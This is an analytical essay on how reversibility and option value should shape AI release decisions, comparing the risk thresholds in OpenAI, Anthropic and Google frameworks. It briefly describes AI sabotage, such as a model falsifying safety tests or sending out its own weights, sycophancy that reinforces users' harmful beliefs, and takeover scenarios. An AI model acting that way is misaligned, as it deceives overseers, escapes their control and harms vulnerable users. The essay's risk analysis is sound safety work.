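Suppose a company could release a model in either of two periods. The model yields a benefit of 10 in each period that people use it. It also has a 0.2 probability of doing harm of 40 per period. Before the second period, everyone learns whether the model is harmful, even if the company has not released it.

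If the company releases the model now, the expected value of the first period is 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2. The expected value of the second period depends on whether withdrawing the model would stop the harm.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, and withdrawal ends the harm | 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 10 |
| Release now, and the harm continues regardless | 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 40) = 2 | 4 |
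| Wait, then release only if the model is safe | 0 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 8 |

If withdrawal ends the harm, the company should release the model now, because releasing is worth 10 and waiting is worth 8. If the harm continues regardless, it should wait, because waiting is still worth 8 and releasing is worth only 4. The model is equally likely to be harmful in both cases, and the harm per period is the same. In the second row, the company leaves a harmful model in use because withdrawing it would lose the benefit of 10 without preventing any of the harm.

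The difference arises because the company can make good use of the information after release only if withdrawal works. Without the information, releasing the model now would be worth 4 in either case, and waiting would be worth 2. When withdrawal works, the information adds 6 to both options, so it gives the company no extra reason to wait. When the harm continues despite withdrawal, the information adds 6 to the value of waiting but nothing to the value of releasing.

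Economists define quasi-option value slightly differently. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) defines it as the amount by which learning raises the value of waiting, which here is 8 − 2 = 6. The OECD prefers to compare waiting with the best choice available to someone who must commit today, which gives 8 − 4 = 4. On either definition, a company that overlooked what it would learn by waiting would compare 4 for releasing now with 2 for waiting, and release the model too early.

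Reversibility is a matter of degree in this example too, because withdrawal might stop only some of the harm. If a quarter of the harm continues, releasing now and withdrawing a harmful model is worth 2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8, the same as waiting. If more than a quarter continues, waiting is better. So under these assumptions, a harm that the company could mostly stop might still justify a check before release.

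The seriousness of a harm matters even when no options are lost, because withdrawing a model, even if it works perfectly, does not undo the harm done in the first period. If that harm were 60 instead of 40, releasing now would be worth 10 − 0.2 × 60 + 8 = 6, while waiting would still be worth 8. Waiting would then be the better choice even though the model could be withdrawn.

The example assumes that the company knows the probability of harm and can express harms and benefits on one scale, though Sunstein's point about unique losses is a reason to doubt the second assumption. It also assumes that the company learns the truth perfectly and at no cost, and that it counts harm to other people as fully as its own profits. If it counted only a quarter of the harm, it would value immediate release at 16 and waiting at 8, even when the harm was irreversible.

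#### When only a release reveals the truth

The most doubtful assumption is that the company learns the truth while it waits. Fisher and Hanemann call this "independent learning", because the information does not depend on going ahead with the project. They contrast it with "dependent learning", in which someone has to begin the project to find out how it will turn out. For example, an oil company may have to drill to discover whether there is enough oil under the seabed, but it could study the surrounding wildlife without drilling.

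AI companies face both situations. They can test in a laboratory whether a model can break into a computer, but they would find it much harder to learn there whether people become lonelier after using the model for a year.

If the harm continues regardless and only a release reveals it, a company that waits will know nothing new when it decides in the second period. It could also start by releasing the model to 10 percent of users.

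| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then release to everyone | 0 | 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 | 2 |
| Release to everyone now | 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 40) = 2 | 4 |
| Release to 10 percent now, then to everyone if safe | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.1 × (10 − 40) = 7.4 | 7.6 |

The value of waiting has fallen from 8 to 2, so a full release is now better than waiting. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* makes the same point more formally, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. If new information comes only from an irreversible commitment, the usual argument for caution can disappear.

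But the small release is much better than either, because it exposes only a tenth of the users to the danger and still lets the company learn what to do about the rest. In this example, the best release is the smallest one that reveals the truth. The total falls by 0.4 for each additional tenth of users included, until it reaches 4 for a release to everyone.

The value of a small release depends on whether 10 percent is enough to learn from. Fisher and Hanemann make a similar point about development, arguing that the right policy depends on how much development is needed to produce the information. Suppose the small release may reveal nothing, in which case the company releases the model to everyone. The small release is still better than an immediate full release if its chance of revealing the truth is more than one in three. It would be much less useful for a harm that takes years to appear.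 When OpenAI first tried its GPT-4o update on a small number of users, it learned mainly that they liked it.

The example also assumes that a tenth of the users do a tenth of the harm. This may be reasonable for bad advice, but it is less so if the danger comes from one determined attacker who would get into the first group. The small release would then bring all of the expected harm with only a tenth of the benefit in the first period, and its total value would fall from 7.6 to −5. For that kind of danger, who gets early access matters more than how many people get it.

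#### How much this matters in practice

Quasi-option value does not replace ordinary estimates of harm. Fisher and Hanemann agree with a critic that it cannot be measured separately and results from a properly structured analysis. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than estimating ordinary values correctly, such as the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. But a small survey about water quality in an American lake found that people highly valued being able to learn more before committing themselves.

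For AI, the ordinary values are unusually uncertain. A company that doesn't know whether the probability of harm is 0.2 or 0.002 will not get a reliable answer from this arithmetic. At 0.002, releasing now would be worth almost 20 even if the harm were irreversible, and waiting would be worth about 10. The method is more useful for identifying what a company needs to find out, namely whether it can stop the harm and whether it can learn about the harm without a release.

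### How much harm happens before a correction

The worked example divides time into two periods, but a real company might take an hour or a year to respond. A second rule gives a rough estimate of the damage it cannot undo:

**Unrecoverable loss ≈ harm per day × days to detect and correct × share that cannot be repaired**

Here are three invented harms, measured in money for simplicity:

| Harm | Harm per day | Days to detect and correct | Share beyond repair | Unrecoverable loss |
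|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe but obvious | $10 million | 1 | 10% | $1 million |
| Moderate and fairly obvious | $1 million | 10 | 10% | $1 million |
| Mild but hidden | $100,000 | 1,000 | 50% | $50 million |

The mildest harm causes by far the largest loss, because nobody corrects it for almost three years. A company that sorted these harms only by how bad they were on a given day would put its best safeguards in the wrong place.

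Each part of the formula can be reduced in a different way. A company can reduce the harm per day by limiting how many people use a model or what it can do. Better monitoring reduces the number of days. Backups, insurance and medical treatment reduce the share of harm that people cannot repair, although most of these are outside the company's control. Monitoring works well when a company can shorten the delay a lot and the harm in the remaining days is tolerable. If a single day of harm would be catastrophic, even very good monitoring is not enough.

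The formula assumes that the harm is the same every day, but some harms grow. If a harm starts at 1 unit a day and doubles every week, it totals 1,785 units after eight weeks, compared with 56 if it stays constant. Responding after four weeks instead of eight would prevent 94% of the growing harm, but only half of the constant harm. A fast response matters most for harms that spread, such as a computer worm or an epidemic.

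The parts of the formula can also affect one another. The share of harm that can't be repaired often rises with time, as with the loan applicants who lose their homes before the bank notices its mistake. And if withdrawing the model doesn't stop the harm, the number of days keeps growing until something else stops it.

The formula works least well for changes in society's course. A published weapon design may cause no harm for years and then a great deal in a single day. An average daily figure would hide this, and if monitoring had found no victims, the company might conclude that nothing was wrong.

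### What delay costs

One objection to checking before release is that delay also causes irreversible losses. If a model could help doctors diagnose patients correctly, some patients may die because it was released three months late.

Sunstein accepts this kind of objection in environmental policy. If the government delays an oil project for five years, people permanently lose the use of the oil during that time. Reducing one irreversible danger can also increase another, as when a country replaces coal with nuclear power. Sunstein therefore writes of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy, where spending on emissions cuts and the warming itself may both be irreversible.

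So irreversibility alone cannot justify a delay. Arrow and Fisher wrote only that it reduces the expected benefits of an action, which someone must still weigh against the costs. In the worked example, a company that waits gives up a first period with an expected value of 2. If the benefit were 20 per period instead of 10, releasing the model now would be worth 24 and waiting would be worth 16, even if the harm continued regardless. Any benefit above about 13.3 per period would justify immediate release.

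The formula allows a similar comparison. Suppose a 30-day check costs $1 million a day in lost benefits, or $30 million in all, and has a 10% chance of preventing the unrecoverable loss. For the hidden harm in the table, which would cost $50 million, the expected saving is $5 million, so the check is not worthwhile. For a harm that would cost $5 billion, the expected saving is $500 million, so the check is easily worth the delay.

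The two kinds of loss often differ in how long they last. A short delay means losing the benefits of a short period, after which people can have the model. A persistent harm may continue indefinitely. If the worked example had twelve periods instead of two and the harm were irreversible, releasing the model immediately would be worth 24, and waiting one period would be worth 88. The longer the harm lasts compared with the check, the weaker the objection becomes.

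This reply doesn't work for every delay. The forum post on option value notes that waiting sometimes means missing an important opportunity. A model that finds security flaws is most useful to defenders before attackers have a similar one, and a delay of a few months might lose that advantage. A company can reduce this loss by giving defenders early access, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra, and keeping the model from most other people until the checks are finished.

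Delay is also hard to defend if nobody learns anything from it. In the worked example, releasing immediately is worth 4, while waiting is worth 8 with new information and 2 without it. A company that postpones a release should therefore be able to name the test it is waiting for and explain which results would change its decision. A fixed six-month delay with no such test would keep a useful model from people and might teach the company nothing.

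Sunstein argues that waiting to learn more makes sense only if little is lost in the meantime. He is replying to people who think countries should study climate change for longer before paying to cut emissions, and he points out that greenhouse gases continue to accumulate during the research. A government that waits for better evidence before requiring checks on AI is in a similar position, since companies continue to release models while it waits.

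## Do the lines follow reversibility?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all mention reversibility, or something close to it, in their frameworks, but none uses it as the main test for which harms to list. If they sorted harms by reversibility alone, they would set thresholds for irreversible harms and leave the rest to monitoring.

### Reversibility in the companies' own words

OpenAI comes closest to following reversibility, because the last of its five criteria for tracking a risk is that the outcome is "instantaneous or irremediable". A sudden harm can meet this criterion even if people can repair it. OpenAI calls a harm irremediable only when no feasible remedy exists.

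If someone poisons a city's water and people drink it before anyone finds out, the harm is immediate. If the authorities find out first but have no other supply and no treatment, the harm is inevitable. If they can shut off the water in time, the harm is neither immediate nor inevitable, although the poison is just as deadly. OpenAI's criterion therefore depends mostly on whether anyone can still prevent the harm. A permanent harm can fall outside it if the harm arrives slowly enough for someone to stop it.

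OpenAI's reasons for its thresholds are mixed too. For the Critical biological threshold, it mentions millions of deaths and "few available societal safeguards", which fits the criterion well. For the High cyber threshold, it worries that automation could multiply existing kinds of attack and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. That harm would be serious, but defenders might restore the balance with better tools. The High threshold for AI self-improvement is mainly an early milestone, by which OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the security and safety research it will need at the Critical level.

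Only one of Anthropic's four thresholds refers to irreversibility. It covers AI sabotage that would "irreversibly" raise the chance of a later catastrophe. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic adds that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. This makes sense for most of the cases it has in mind. Staff who discover that a model has falsified a safety test can rerun the test without that model's help, but if they don't notice, they may build a dangerous successor. Some sabotage would be irreversible even if noticed, such as a model sending its weights to outsiders.

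On this definition, whether a harm is reversible depends on how good the monitoring is. A company therefore can't argue that monitoring is enough because a harm is reversible, since calling the harm reversible already assumes that the monitoring works. Everyday harms could also be irreversible in Anthropic's sense, for example if a chatbot slowly made its users dependent and nobody noticed, but Anthropic applies the idea only to sabotage.

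Anthropic bases its other thresholds on severity and speed. It fears that automated research could improve AI so fast that all the other threats on its list would develop very quickly.

Google chooses its risk domains by severity and likelihood, and does not mention reversibility at that stage. It raises related considerations later, when it explains how well developers should protect the weights of a model that has reached a threshold. It notes that defences against some weapons are hard to build. For cyberattacks, it expects automated defence and "social adaptation" to limit the damage from stolen weights, and for manipulation it cites the slower pace of the harm. It still recommends the same security level for all three risks.

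Permanence seems to make a difference only for AI research. Google recommends a higher security level for models that have accelerated it, partly because their theft could affect society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI, with "long-lasting consequences". Considering reversibility is reasonable here, since nobody can recall stolen weights. But Google recommends security levels only for harms it has already listed, so this reasoning doesn't explain how a harm gets on the list.

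### Ten harms compared

The table compares ten harms by whether people could undo them and whether anyone would notice in time. These are rough judgements, and individual cases vary.

| Harm | Can people undo it? | Would anyone notice in time? | Which companies have a threshold for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No, and an epidemic may keep spreading | Perhaps during preparation, but often too late after an attack | All three |
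| Cyberattack | Partly; engineers can restore systems but can't retrieve stolen data | Disruption, yes; theft, often not | OpenAI and Google |
| Automated AI research | Hardly, once the results have spread | Perhaps late, because a faster pace shows only after it has begun | All three |
| Sabotage by a model | Often, if someone finds it | Often not, because the model may hide it | Anthropic, and Google at its lower level; OpenAI has only Research Categories |
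| Mass manipulation | Partly; people can change their minds, but an election result usually stands | Uncertain | Google, as an exploratory threshold |
| Suicide linked to chatbot use | No | Sometimes, if the company recognises the warning signs | None |
| Intimate deepfakes (fake sexual images of real people) | Mostly not, because copies remain | Usually only after someone has shared them | None |
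| Discrimination | Partly, through compensation or a new decision | Often not, because each person sees only one decision | None |
| Job loss | Partly; people may find other work but lose years of income | Yes, though the cause is hard to establish | None |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | None |

Reversibility poorly predicts which harms the companies list. Five of these harms look very hard to undo: biological weapons, automated research, suicide, intimate deepfakes and gradual loss of influence. The companies have thresholds for only the first two. Two companies also list cyberattacks, although engineers can repair much of the damage. How hard a harm is to detect helps explain the thresholds for sabotage, but it would also be a reason to list discrimination.

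#### Recoverable damage on the list

OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage as a severe harm even if nobody dies. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, $200 billion is less than three days' output. If a cyberattack closed the banks for a week and cost that much, engineers could restore the accounts from backups and the economy could eventually make up most of the loss. But some people would not recover, such as the owners of small firms that went bankrupt during the closure.

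Listing an attack like this is still sensible, because a harm can be bad enough to justify a check before release even if it ends as soon as someone corrects it. But in that case, the size of the damage justifies the check much more than its permanence does.

#### Permanent harm off the list

Suicide is the clearest mismatch in the other direction. A company can correct the model for later users, which makes the release reversible, but it can't do anything for the person who has died.

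Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites publicly documented cases of delusions and suicidality as a sign that some kinds of intensive chatbot use may be linked to clinical harm in vulnerable people. Jedlička also connects these cases to sycophancy, because a model optimised to please or engage its users may reinforce harmful beliefs and intentions. The cases don't show how often the harm would have happened without a chatbot, but they show that the worry is about permanent injury to particular people as well as unpleasant conversations.

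Intimate deepfakes differ from suicide because the victim may never have used the model. A website can delete the image, but the victim can't know who saved a copy. The most reliable protection is a model that won't make the image, and a company can test for that before release.

### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) explains that people often separate social risks from existential ones partly by whether society could recover. They usually treat discrimination, misinformation and job loss as limited and recoverable, whereas an existential catastrophe would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh argues that this division overlooks how social harms might combine to cause an existential catastrophe.

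She contrasts two hypotheses. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her main illustration is set in 2040. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake media have made it hard to know what is true, governments watch their citizens closely, and badly secured household devices give hackers an easy way in. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Because people no longer trust official information, governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

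A healthier society might have got through the same blackout in a few weeks. So whether a cyberattack is reversible can depend on earlier harms, including some that companies leave off their lists.

Harms can also become permanent by accumulating faster than people can repair them. Suppose courts can settle 10,000 complaints a year about unfair automated decisions but receive 12,000. The courts could settle any one of them, but after ten years 20,000 people would be waiting. If the delays led people to stop trusting the courts, the problem could become harder to fix even if complaints later fell.

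A company that assessed each harm separately could correctly call every one recoverable and still contribute to an unrecoverable outcome. Kasirzadeh calls the division of risks among separate frameworks "the risk fragmentation problem" and thinks it leaves gaps where risks can build up unnoticed.

She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. This is only half convincing. The pandemic shows that shocks spread quickly, but most countries recovered, partly because scientists shared their work across borders. Her scenario shows that an accumulative catastrophe is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

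Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, though she accepts that researchers don't yet know which early warning signs to look for. She proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they found, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. Central oversight of the most advanced AI would continue alongside this network. An AI company could give the network useful data, but testing its own model couldn't replace it.

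### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow change that might never involve a sudden collapse. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Shops sell what ordinary people want because those people have money, which most of them earn by working.

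If AI did most of the work more cheaply, this dependence would weaken. Employers would need workers less, so a strike would put less pressure on them. A government that got most of its revenue by taxing AI companies' profits would have less reason to keep its citizens productive and represented. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that didn't. This could happen without any AI system disobeying its instructions or seeking power.

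In the milder version, people stay rich through investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible".

They give several reasons why people might not stop it. Rapid growth could hide the change, because the usual economic statistics would look good. Companies could use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People would also stop learning skills they expected AI to replace, which would make it harder to go back.

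Neither a check before release nor one company's monitoring fits gradual disempowerment well. The same model can help a doctor or replace one, depending on what the hospital decides, so testing the model alone would reveal little. Withdrawing it would not help much if the hospital could switch to a competitor's. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and they don't think making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would be enough.

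OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, sets out the company's core belief that AI should maximise human empowerment and keep people in control. OpenAI also wants limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its Preparedness Framework partly addresses this concern, since it tracks self-improvement partly because of the risk of losing control of an AI system. But the framework has no threshold for a slow loss of human influence over the economy or government. Limits on superintelligence might not prevent that loss either, since an AI system could replace most workers by being only a little better or cheaper than they are.

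#### Would people resist?

Jedlička's main criticism is that both accounts leave out how societies correct themselves through protest, political organising and demands for new laws. Psychologists have found that when people feel someone is threatening a freedom they value, they often try to restore it. Other people may grow attached to AI systems and campaign on their behalf, so several futures are possible.

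Resistance might even come before the most powerful systems exist. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a point at which people react to their expectations of advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development. If enough people believed a prediction of disempowerment and acted on it, they could prevent it from coming true.

This is a good argument against treating gradual disempowerment as inevitable, but it is less fair as a criticism that the two papers ignore resistance. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate, and Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. Jedlička also concedes that the gradual scenarios could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a government that suppressed the unrest could end up more firmly in power. The fact that earlier societies corrected themselves in time is also weak evidence about AI,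 because people tend to draw such lessons from the societies that survived.

The disagreement depends largely on timing. A general strike is powerful while employers need workers, and voters have more influence while their wages fund the government. The same protest thirty years later might achieve very little. If so, the chance of a backlash makes a permanent loss less likely, but it is not a good reason to wait for the backlash, especially since a violent conflict could also do permanent damage.

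### Other explanations for the lists

Since reversibility fits poorly, something else must explain most of the sorting. Five other explanations each account for part of it.

| Explanation | What it explains well | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Thresholds for weapons and automated research | The lack of thresholds for job loss and loss of influence, which could affect billions of people |
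| Speed | OpenAI's lack of a threshold for persuasion | Google's threshold for manipulation, which it expects to do harm more slowly |
| Measurability | OpenAI's decision to stop tracking nuclear weapons | The lack of a threshold for self-harm, which OpenAI already tests for |
| Novelty | Thresholds for giving novices the abilities of experts | The lack of a threshold for emotional reliance on chatbots, which is new on its present scale |
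| Cost to the company | The lack of thresholds for engaging conversation and for replacing workers, both of which customers pay for | Thresholds for hacking and AI research, which are also valuable abilities |

Scale explains the sorting best if the companies mainly have single events in mind. One attack that kills 5,000 people is obviously a catastrophe, but a model with hundreds of millions of users could contribute to as many deaths over several years without any day standing out. OpenAI's definition of severe harm could cover these gradual deaths, but all three of its Tracked Categories involve either sudden attacks or a rapid change in AI itself.

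How easily a risk can be measured explains which risks the companies test for better than it explains which ones they consider dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, covers AI research and other fields, but the company evaluates only AI research for now. Google set a threshold for manipulation even though manipulation is hard to measure, and OpenAI tests for self-harm but has not set a threshold for it.

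The cost explanation is harder to judge, because outsiders can't see the companies' motives. Google openly cites "costs to innovation" as one reason against stronger security to prevent the theft of cyber abilities. This shows that cost affects how strict the precautions are, but it is little evidence of how Google chooses which harms to list.

OpenAI's new monitoring is evidence against a purely commercial explanation. It adds about 20% to computing costs, and Constantin reports that it is mandatory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that wanted only cheap thresholds probably would not have kept one for cyberattacks. But a commercial motive could still affect how OpenAI treats slower harms. Its list would look the same whether it left out emotional reliance to stay focused on catastrophes or because users like a warm and engaging chatbot.

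Another possible explanation is that a capability threshold applies to one model, so it suits harms that one model can make possible. If a model teaches a novice to make a weapon, investigators may be able to trace the attack to that model. Job losses result from the decisions of thousands of employers, who may use several companies' models. This explains quite well why job loss and gradual disempowerment are absent. It doesn't explain why suicide and intimate deepfakes are absent, since investigators may have the conversation or the image to trace.

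Size, speed and a traceable link to one model's abilities together explain most of the lists. They don't explain why Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, which can be large and fast, and which testers can measure better than most harms. The most likely reason, as Williams and Freund suggested, is that Anthropic does not expect hacking to cause a catastrophe.

### A better defence of the present sorting

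The companies could defend their lists on grounds other than reversibility. They could argue that a risk needs a formal check before release if a great loss would occur before anyone could correct the problem. This test combines how large the harm is, how fast it arrives and how soon people would notice it. It would include a severe but repairable cyberattack and exclude a small but permanent harm.

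This principle also gives a reason to treat many deaths in one attack differently from the same number of separate deaths, because a company can learn from the earliest separate ones. Suppose a fault in a chatbot leads to two deaths a day. If the company corrects it after seven weeks, 98 people will have died, compared with 730 if the fault lasts a year. A biological attack may infect all its victims before anyone knows about it, so the company may have no chance to learn from early cases. But spreading deaths over a year saves lives only if the company connects the early ones to its model and corrects the fault.

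#### Lines that the defence supports

The case for checks before release is strongest with biological weapons, since the first successful misuse could start an epidemic. It is also strong with advanced hacking, because a model like Astra, which OpenAI rated as Critical, could do great damage in the time it takes to investigate an alert.

For automated research and sabotage, the same reasoning supports checks during development, because both can do their damage inside a company before any release.

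The defence also supports leaving many ordinary faults to monitoring. If a model gives clumsy advice or makes a mistake in a spreadsheet, users will often notice and the company can fix it. Writing a formal safety case for every such fault would take time away from more dangerous faults.

Job loss can reasonably stay off the companies' lists as well. Governments can see unemployment rising and respond with benefits or training, and they are better placed than an AI company to decide who should pay for them. A test before release would be little help in predicting how many people employers would dismiss.

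#### Lines that it does not support

The defence does not justify Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold. Restricting Claude Mythos Preview makes sense if Anthropic expected attackers to act before it could correct a mistake. By the same reasoning, Anthropic should set a cyber threshold in advance.

OpenAI is only partly justified in leaving persuasion out of its framework entirely, because a persuasion campaign just before an election would leave little time to respond. Google's exploratory threshold fits the reversibility principle better, though it will remain weak until Google can measure what it describes.

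For suicide, the companies would need evidence that they can detect and correct a harmful model before many people die. The evidence so far is not reassuring: OpenAI took about seven weeks to replace a version of GPT-5 that responded badly in difficult mental health conversations. A capability threshold would still be the wrong tool, because the danger does not come from any rare skill. A published minimum score on the tests OpenAI already runs and a requirement to show that its monitoring works would be more useful.

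Monitoring is poorly suited to catching discrimination because users see only their own answers. A tester can send the same question a thousand times, changing only the name or sex of the person asking, so the fault may be easier to find before release than afterwards. It is also better to test for intimate deepfakes early, because a refusal protects the victim completely, while a later ban leaves copies in circulation. Each case does much less harm than the catastrophes on the lists, so these tests need not be as elaborate as a safety case.

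Gradual loss of human influence fits the principle well if Kulveit and colleagues are right, because people could lose the power to correct it before they agreed that anything was wrong. But the companies could not detect it by testing one model at a time. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to develop ways of estimating how much influence people have lost. One measure is the share of national income that goes to workers. Governments could track it while most of their revenue still depends on people having jobs, and decide in advance how large a fall would make them act.
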